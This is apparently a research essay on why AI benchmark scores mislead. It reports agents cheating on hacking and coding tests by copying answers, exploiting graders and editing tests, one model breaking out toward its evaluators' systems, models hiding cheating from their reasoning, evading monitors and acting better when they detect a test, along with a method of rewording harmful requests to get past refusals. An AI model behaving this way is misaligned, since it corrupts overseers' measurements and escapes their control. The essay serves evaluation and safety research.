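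The effect on the overall Cybench results was small. CAISI found three such successes for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model. These four were 0.3% of all runs, which implies a total of about 1,300. CAISI ran some models more often than others, but if it had divided the runs equally among the 14 models it tested on Cybench, GPT-5's three successes would be roughly 3% of its runs. GPT-5 and o3 were also among the most capable agents tested, so the walkthroughs slightly exaggerated their lead.

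The 4.8% for CVE-Bench comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks. With so few tasks, a loophole in one can raise a model's score by as much as 6.7 percentage points.

Published answers can matter far more than they did on Cybench. CAISI's *Background* cites the company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers on a website. When Scale AI blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%. Unlike contamination, looking up answers can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model, because the agent finds them during the test.

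CAISI's instructions for Cybench didn't forbid agents from looking for flags online, so the agents that looked weren't breaking a stated rule. CAISI still counts their successes as cheating because it defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the model understood.

### Reading the transcripts

CAISI found these cases with a tool that uses language models to read the transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that early versions deliberately flagged too much, such as every internet search, and people then checked the flagged runs and refined the criteria. The tool combines the verdicts of several models. It became much more reliable once those models could see the intended solution, because competition organisers hide flags in so many ways that an honest solution can look suspicious to a reader who doesn't know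 the task.

People confirmed every success in the table, but they didn't read every transcript. The percentages are therefore lower bounds.

Failed attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, and none guessed correctly. Some agents edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this made no difference because the grader restores the original tests before using them.

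CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, agents can install software and visit approved websites, because they had also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Blocking all internet access could make a model look less capable than it would be if a real attacker used it.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. One of the nine models in AISI's case study refused the task in about 30% of its runs, often by submitting an apology in place of the flag. The grader recorded these runs as failures, just as it would if the model had tried and lacked the skill. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

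### Rule-breaking in the UK institute's tests

In July 2026, AISI published a study of five frontier models in its capture-the-flag tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using an action that is outside the task's scope, or against its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. This is narrower than CAISI's definition, which also covers loopholes that no rule mentions. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

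| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

For GPT-5.4 this was 67 of 475 runs, and the other models' percentages are also consistent with 475 runs each. With that many runs, a gap of about four points between two models could easily be due to chance, so the order of the three GPT models means little. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more.

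A language model did the counting here too, and it may have missed some cases. But it counted attempts, and failed attempts don't raise a score. Even if every attempt the monitor detected for GPT-5.4 had succeeded, the model's success rate would have risen by at most 14.1 points.

AISI says that its staff check transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. It can't be certain, because reviewers can't count the cheating they overlooked.

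When asked, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. A reviewer therefore needs the record of actions as well as the model's account.

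In one run, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model persisted until it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from outside. This became a security incident, which set off an alert but did no damage. In a much larger incident in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

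Some newer models cheat much less often on other tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. A low rate is reassuring only if it also holds outside tests. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one model's rate fell from 34% to 7% when its instructions mentioned that it was in a benchmark.

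### How a counting rule changes a time horizon

METR measures models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

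log(p / (1 − p)) = s × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

A made-up example with two task lengths shows how much h can depend on the way cheating is counted. A model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. In 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40, fails in 25 and cheats successfully in 35. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate at 16 hours is 40%. The left-hand side of the formula then falls from 2.20 at one hour to −0.41 at 16 hours. That is about 0.65 for each of the four doublings in task length, so it reaches zero after 3.4 doublings, at about 10 hours. The table compares this result with the other ways of counting and with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

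| Treatment of cheating | Example: success at 16 hours | Example: time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 10 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 62% | 34 hours | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | 75% | 256 hours | over 270 hours |

In the example, the success rate at 16 hours less than doubles, but the time horizon grows 25-fold. Counting the cheating as success flattens the curve so much that it reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task tested, which makes the time horizon an extrapolation. METR warns that its task set gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

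All three rules have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding those runs overstates a model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, compared with 5 to 40 hours when cheating counted as failure.

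The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. That judgment depends partly on figures from the company whose model was being evaluated, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

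The amount of cheating also depends on the design of the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 exploited flaws in the scoring over 43 times more often in one group of tasks than in another. In the first group, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have made cheating easier to think of and to carry out. Those tasks were also harder and had a different setup, so METR couldn't be sure of the cause.

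In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators would still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats.

### Agents that do nothing and tasks with no solution

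One easy way to find some flaws without reading transcripts is to run a control agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. For these tasks, the grader checks only that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns an empty response passes. The do-nothing agent scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

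With 38% as the baseline instead of chance, the GPT-4o agent's corrected score is (0.35 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about −0.05. The agent could still have some ability, since it may have earned its points on tasks that required real work, but the total doesn't show which tasks it passed. Separate scores for the possible and impossible tasks would show this, and the do-nothing agent would score close to zero on the possible ones.

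Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them because it could access the grading tests. Testing with an agent that does nothing wouldn't have revealed this flaw, since exploiting it requires action. Other flaws made scores too low. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points. Running a known correct solution through the grader can reveal this kind of fault.

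Evaluators can also give agents tasks that have no honest solution. An agent that passes such a task must have done so some other way. CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no such trend among the five models it tested, but most of its tasks were solvable and its sample was small.

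Impossible tasks probably overstate how often a model cheats in ordinary work, because an agent that can't succeed honestly has more opportunity and more reason to try something else. They are better for showing whether a model will exploit a weak grader than for measuring how much of an existing score is false. The τ-bench tasks differ because their grader is supposed to reward an agent for recognising that the request is impossible.

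### Questions about code without the code

Researchers can also withhold the code, much as others withheld the images in medical tests. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models an issue from SWE-bench Verified and the name of the project, and asked which file needed repair. The models couldn't see the project's files or a list of them. The best model, o3, named a correct file 76% of the time.

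Some issues mention the file, and a model that knows a popular project well could often infer it. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on newer issues from the same projects and on issues from seven other popular Python projects. They also calculated separate scores for issues that contained neither file paths nor import statements. The table shows o3's results.

| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
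|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

The highest score on other projects is 53% in the study's text, slightly lower than in its chart. The 47% in the last row suggests that a model can name many files from general knowledge and the wording of the issue. The extra 20 points or so on SWE-bench Verified are more suspicious. Models don't show this advantage on newer issues in the same projects, so familiarity with the projects alone doesn't seem to explain it. Memory of the particular issues is a likely cause, although the newer issues may also be harder.

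In another test, Liang and colleagues showed models only the code just before a repair. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the repair exactly in 31.6% of the issues. Some of these pieces may have been short and easy to guess, and the test did not include a comparison with unfamiliar projects.

Finding the file is only the first step of a repair, and in the real benchmark the agent can search the code. These results show that a model could rely on memory, but they don't measure how much its score depends on memory.

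Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring that dependence. They kept the code available but disguised it by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code without changing what it does. A part of the code called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues that four models solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

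To check whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to understand, Chen and colleagues applied it to issues created after the models' release. The models needed more steps on these issues but solved about as many as they did without the disguise. They therefore seem to have done worse on SWE-bench Verified because they could no longer rely on familiarity with the original code. Radar classifiers similarly lose accuracy when researchers put MSTAR vehicles on different ground, although the coding models kept most of their score.

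Whether this familiarity is a shortcut depends on how the model is used. It helps a developer who works on one of those 12 public projects, but not a company with private code, where an agent may spend longer searching and solve a smaller share of problems than it did on the benchmark.

### When an unintended route is evidence of skill

In a hacking test, bypassing the test can show the ability that evaluators are worried about. The model that tried to enter AISI's evaluation systems was attacking a real target, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. A grader would record that run as a failure, so evaluators who used only the score might judge a model that broke out of a test to be less dangerous than one that solved an easy task.

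This objection is strongest when the same route would work outside the test. Copying a flag from a published walkthrough is weak evidence, because real targets' secrets aren't posted online. Finding public information about a known security flaw is better evidence, since human attackers do that too. CAISI acknowledges that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of what a model can do. The successes on CVE-Bench fall in between, because the agents did affect the server but didn't show that they could exploit the flaw the task was about, which might have allowed much more harm.

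An agent shouldn't get full marks for passing a test by an unintended route, even if the route took skill. An agent that finds the hidden answer to a 16-hour programming task has shown some skill at finding weaknesses, but not that it can do 16 hours of programming. METR's figure of over 270 hours is therefore a poor measure of either ability. It would be more useful to report the score for intended solutions and describe the unintended routes separately, including how difficult they were and whether they would work on a real system.

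METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

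## Safety tests whose wording reveals the expected behaviour

A model may refuse to help with a crime in a safety test because its answer would cause harm, because the request contains an alarming word, or because the situation looks like a test. The score is the same in all three cases, but the reason matters once the model is deployed, because a criminal can leave out the alarming word and most situations don't look like tests.

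### Harmful requests without the alarming words

Developers and researchers often measure refusals with public sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that these requests rely heavily on phrases like "without getting caught", which someone with a real criminal purpose would have little reason to include. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are also nearly identical to another in the set. A model that refuses one will probably refuse its near-copy, so the set contains far fewer than 520 independent tests.

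Golchin and Wetter removed near-copies, keeping one request from each group, and had a language model rewrite those that remained without the alarming phrases, preserving their purpose and relevant details. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across ten models.

| Dataset | Requests | Original wording | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
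| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The rise was large for every model. On AdvBench, Gemini 3 Pro went from 2% to 83% and GPT-4o from 0% to 81%. The original scores also did not predict which models would do better on the rewritten requests. GPT-4o tied for the fewest harmful answers on HarmBench's original wording (0.5%) and gave the most after the rewriting (89%). Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two sets of HarmBench scores is about −0.1.

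Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming phrases largely cause refusals. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because rewriting the requests to remove those phrases also changed other things about them. A further control would make the same other changes but keep the alarming phrases. In addition, the same model, GPT-5.1, rewrote the requests and judged whether the answers were harmful.

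Relying on such phrases is also not necessarily a mistake. A pharmacist who hears a customer ask for something untraceable has a better reason to refuse than one who hears only the name of a drug. A model that refuses an openly harmful request but answers a disguised one may be judging intent from the evidence it has. Even if that is reasonable, a refusal rate measured on openly harmful requests is weak evidence of how the model will treat people who hide their purpose.

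*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested the influence of words without rewriting anything. It sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120: harmful with alarming words, harmful without them, harmless but harmful-sounding, and plainly harmless. It then fitted a formula for the probability p of a refusal:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 5.12 × harm + 2.20 × words

Here "harm" and "words" are each 1 if the prompt has that property and 0 if it doesn't. Real harm multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^5.12, or about 170, and alarming words multiply them by e^2.20, or about 9. On these figures, harm affects refusals far more than alarming words do, which seems to contradict Golchin and Wetter.

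Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts as a cue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* uses a fixed list of words, and its examples of harmful prompts without alarming words include a request for help to "commit insider trading". Golchin and Wetter give that phrase as an example of an alarming cue. So the prompts in this group could still state the crime openly. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different datasets, so the estimate for harm may include differences in style between them.

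### Harmless requests with alarming words

The same formula describes the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen program, because it sounds alarming. If a model refuses 1% of plainly harmless prompts, multiplying the odds of refusal by 9 raises the rate to about 8% for harmless prompts with alarming words.

Harmless details can also become cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a language model to remove only the harmful part of a harmful request, then checks with GPT-4o that the rest is acceptable to answer. A model that still refuses must be reacting to the harmless context. As a hypothetical example, a model trained to refuse a request about poisoning a neighbour's dog might become wary of questions about dogs and neighbours. The dog would be a cue like the meadow in MSTAR, because it was present whenever the correct answer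 was "refuse".

A model can both refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. Golchin and Wetter describe Claude Sonnet 3.7 as known for refusing too much, yet it gave harmful answers to 80% of the rewritten AdvBench requests. Making such a model more cautious about alarming words would raise its score on the original requests, annoy more users and do little about disguised requests. To notice this, developers need to measure both error rates on prompts where alarming wording and harm don't always occur together.

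### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A whole scenario can reveal the expected behaviour even if no single word does. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They used AUC, as in the pneumonia study, to score how well each model ranked tests above real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

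Models can find it easy to tell tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes were real conversations in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

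A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Researchers therefore also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats this count as a lower bound on awareness and the answer to a direct question as something closer to an upper bound. These bounds can be far apart. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

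How often a model mentions that it might be in a test doesn't always match how well it can recognise one when asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research assistant in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17% of runs with reasoning, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the sabotage tests from real use.

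Souly and colleagues also separated two sources of suspicion, the task and the simulated environment. They summarised real coding jobs from their own institute and ran them through their simulator. Models could hardly distinguish these runs from the real ones, and the best reached 62% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, which used the same simulator, so the task itself must have revealed the test, and better simulation can't fix that. But if a model met such tasks equally often in real use, it would be suspicious there too, and its behaviour in the test would still be representative.

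### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Evidence that a model recognises a test doesn't prove that it behaves differently as a result, just as information in the clutter of a radar image doesn't prove that a network uses it. Claude Sonnet 5 may illustrate the difference. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that the model appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

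To show that a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the rest of the situation the same. One crude way is to mention a benchmark in the instructions, as in the cheating experiment described earlier. Anthropic has tried the reverse, making a model less able to represent that it is in a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that in about 52,000 runs of scenarios that tempt a model to deceive people for its own benefit, Sonnet 4.5 did so twice, whereas earlier Claude models had consistently crossed ethical lines. Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than those models to consider that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested the model for Anthropic, couldn't rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

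The experiment works on the model's internal state, which at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. Anthropic ran the model on pairs of sentences, for example one in which the assistant is undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and one in which it is having a conversation with a user. The difference between the two resulting lists is a direction that should represent testing. Anthropic then subtracted a multiple of it throughout the test scenarios:

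new state = old state − strength × (state for "testing" − state for "conversation")

Four directions came from pairs of this kind. Ten others were features, which are patterns that a separate analysis had found in the model's internal state. Anthropic gave them labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic suppressed one direction at a time and counted harmful actions in three sets of scenarios. The "honeypots" in the table are invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files while logging is switched off.

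| Scenarios | Runs mentioning a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength on the honeypots. This reduced the model's mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model is not enough to make it misbehave.

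The 8% or 9% was the highest result among fourteen directions. Most produced between 0% and 5%, so the highest probably overstates the effect of a typical direction. But suppression didn't remove all mentions of testing, so removing awareness completely could have a larger effect.

A simpler way to correct for awareness is to drop the runs in which the model mentions a test. On the honeypots, that leaves fewer than 20 of the 100 runs. Seeing no misaligned actions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% (0.86²⁰ is roughly 5%), so the remaining runs couldn't have ruled out the rate Anthropic found. This method also fails if the model recognises a test without mentioning it. In at least one case, suppression changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a scenario where it had not mentioned testing.

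Awareness seems to explain more of the improvement over Sonnet 4 in some scenarios than in others. On the honeypots, suppressing it reversed as much as 9 of the 11 percentage points of improvement. On research sabotage, it reversed a few of more than 40. The honeypots were also very similar to scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so good behaviour on them was already weaker evidence, much like accuracy on MSTAR's standard test.

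Removing a random feature as a control only shows the effect of removing something irrelevant. A direction labelled "fake or suspicious content" might also carry some of the caution that a model needs to notice fraud, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour directly, whether or not the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic considers this less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

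Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. It suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. The misbehaviour that appeared was mostly passive, such as going along with harmful instructions. These findings make the model less alarming, but a test that provides such a reminder still overstates how well the model will behave without it.

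In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It suppressed three directions, for awareness of testing, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The controls came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppression moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. It had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

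Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, gives another reason to think that awareness of being tested isn't the main explanation for the model's improvement. Sonnet 4.5 also improved on parts of the evaluation that give it too little context to tell a test from an identical situation in real use. Mowshowitz still thinks awareness had some effect in many places, including some that the card doesn't mention.

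In all three scenarios of a test suite about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was in a test, according to a passage from its system card quoted by the software developer Willison. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

### Tests built from real conversations

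If models can tell that artificial scenarios are artificial, an obvious remedy is to test them on real ones. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations from an existing model, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then measured how often the replies contained 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with the new model's behaviour after release.

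This greatly reduced awareness. On all three of their measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones, while the rates in traditional alignment tests were about 18 to 1,500 times the real rates. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation also predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories where both methods were available.

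Its estimates of the rates themselves were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can reduce.

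Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the software's responses. With no special help, its imitation was mistaken for the real thing by a judging model in 11.6% of comparisons. That rose to 49.5% when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judging model couldn't tell them apart.

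Even a realistic simulation of ordinary conversations can miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Safety researchers write artificial scenarios to study situations that are rare or haven't happened yet.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make test scenarios more lifelike. In these tests, one model invents a situation step by step and plays the users and the software, while the model under test responds. They had a copy of the tested model criticise each invented step and choose the most realistic version. Then they asked the tested model whether the finished transcript or a real conversation was more realistic. Sonnet 4.6 chose the test in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. The figure rose from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. All three are far below 50%, the rate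 expected if the model could not tell the test from a real conversation.

The models also behaved differently in the more realistic tests. The original scenarios tended to make the harm obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually, the model often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. This resembles what Golchin and Wetter found with single requests. GPT-5.5, however, showed less concerning behaviour in the realistic versions. Its failures in the original scenarios had mostly been drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic versions no longer included the situations that led to them. Changes in misbehaviour therefore only partly measure awareness, because making a scenario more realistic can also change what it tests.

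### The position in late 2026

Recent models appear to notice tests more often. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read alongside the findings on awareness.

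In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

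A steady score is hard to interpret when awareness is rising. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and then

misbehaviour when unaware = observed misbehaviour / (1 − share of runs recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test. If its observed rate of misbehaviour stays at 2% while the share of runs it recognises as tests rises from 40% to 60%, its rate when unaware has risen from 3.3% to 5%. Anthropic's experiments suggest that real models are not this extreme, since suppressing awareness left most of their good behaviour in place. However, those experiments were on Claude models and don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour depends on recognising a test.

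The uncertainty affects overall judgments of risk as well as individual scores. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, because of recent incidents in hacking tests. METR examined the reasoning for the "low" rating in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

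As models become more capable, limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance, so more depends on behavioural tests and monitoring. METR also had doubts about the monitoring. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

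## What the cases share, where they differ and which checks work

In the radar, medical and frontier-model tests, a program could reach the right answer through a shortcut, and the score alone didn't show whether it had. The shortcuts differ widely. A radar network learns its cue from the training images, a language model exploits the habits of question writers, and an agent can look up the answer during the test.

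| Test | Ability it targets | Cue | How researchers found the cue | Result without the ability, or without the cue | From first use to publication of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Recognising a vehicle | Ground around it | Removed the ground, later trained networks on the ground alone | 73.3% from the ground (chance 10%) | 6 years (1998–2004) |
| ATRNet-STAR | Recognising a vehicle | Ground around it | Trained networks on the ground alone | 63.3% from the ground (chance 2.5%) | Under 2 years (2025–2026) |
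| Pooled chest X-rays | Seeing pneumonia | The patient's hospital | Ranked patients by hospital | AUC of 0.861 from the hospital (chance 0.5) | None: the team that pooled the data found it |
| 175 medical image questions | Reading the image | Text and answer options | Left out the image | 37.7% without the image (chance 20%) | None: the team that selected the questions found it |
| WMDP biology | Hazardous knowledge | Wording and length of options | Counted the longest answers, later hid the questions | 54.7% from the options (chance 25%) | 7 months (2024) |
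| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing code | Familiarity with the projects | Hid the code | 76% named the right file, against 55% on other projects | Under a year (2024–2025) |
| Cybench | Hacking | Published walkthroughs | Read transcripts | At least 0.3% of runs succeeded this way | Over a year (2024–2025) |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Alarming phrases | Reworded the requests | Harmful answers rose from 3.9% to 87.5% | 2 to 3 years (2023–2026) |
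| Honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behaving well in real use | Signs of a test | Suppressed the model's internal sense of being tested | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 9% | Not known |

After correction for guessing, the two radar scores are 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.40 for WMDP and 0.22 for the medical questions. The radar cues aren't necessarily stronger by the same ratio, because the radar networks had trained on the benchmark's own backgrounds and the language models had no comparable training.

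The delays look shorter for recent tests, but a test from 2024 can't yet have a delay of six years, and cues that nobody has found aren't in the table. Researchers can also find a flaw while studying something else. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a study of how to remove hazardous knowledge from models, first reported WMDP's flaw. It found that the longest answer was correct in 42% of the biology questions. It also found that a small model, Gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and still got 39 of them right in every order when the question was hidden. The 39 are weak evidence, much weaker than the 42%, because a model with firm but arbitrary preferences among four answers would be right about a quarter of the time.

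### Withholding the essential part

Hiding the vehicle, the image, the question or the code exposed more of these cues than any other check, and it takes little extra work. According to Shaya, the two radar controls, background-only and target-only, together add two training runs per setting.

The check misses cues that work only in combination with the hidden part. Suppose the scans in a yes-or-no test are either bright or dark, the questions use either "visible" or "present", and all four combinations are equally common. The answer happens to be "yes" whenever a bright scan comes with "visible" or a dark one with "present", and "no" otherwise. A program that uses only the text scores 50%, so a test without the images would find nothing wrong. Brightness alone also gives 50%, but a program that uses both can score 100% without examining any anatomy.

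Hiding the vehicle also couldn't have revealed the viewing-angle cue in radar, because the angle changes the image of the vehicle itself.

The opposite control gives the model only the essential part of the input. In radar, it showed that networks don't need the ground, since they reached 98.5% on MSTAR from a square around the vehicle. The closest equivalent in language tests is the fill-in version of WMDP, which keeps the question but hides the options. The strongly filtered model fell to chance on this version, although it had kept about half of the unfiltered model's corrected score on the full test. However, this control depends on separating the essential part cleanly from the rest, which neither Shaya's square nor automatic outlining did.

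### What an options-only score proves

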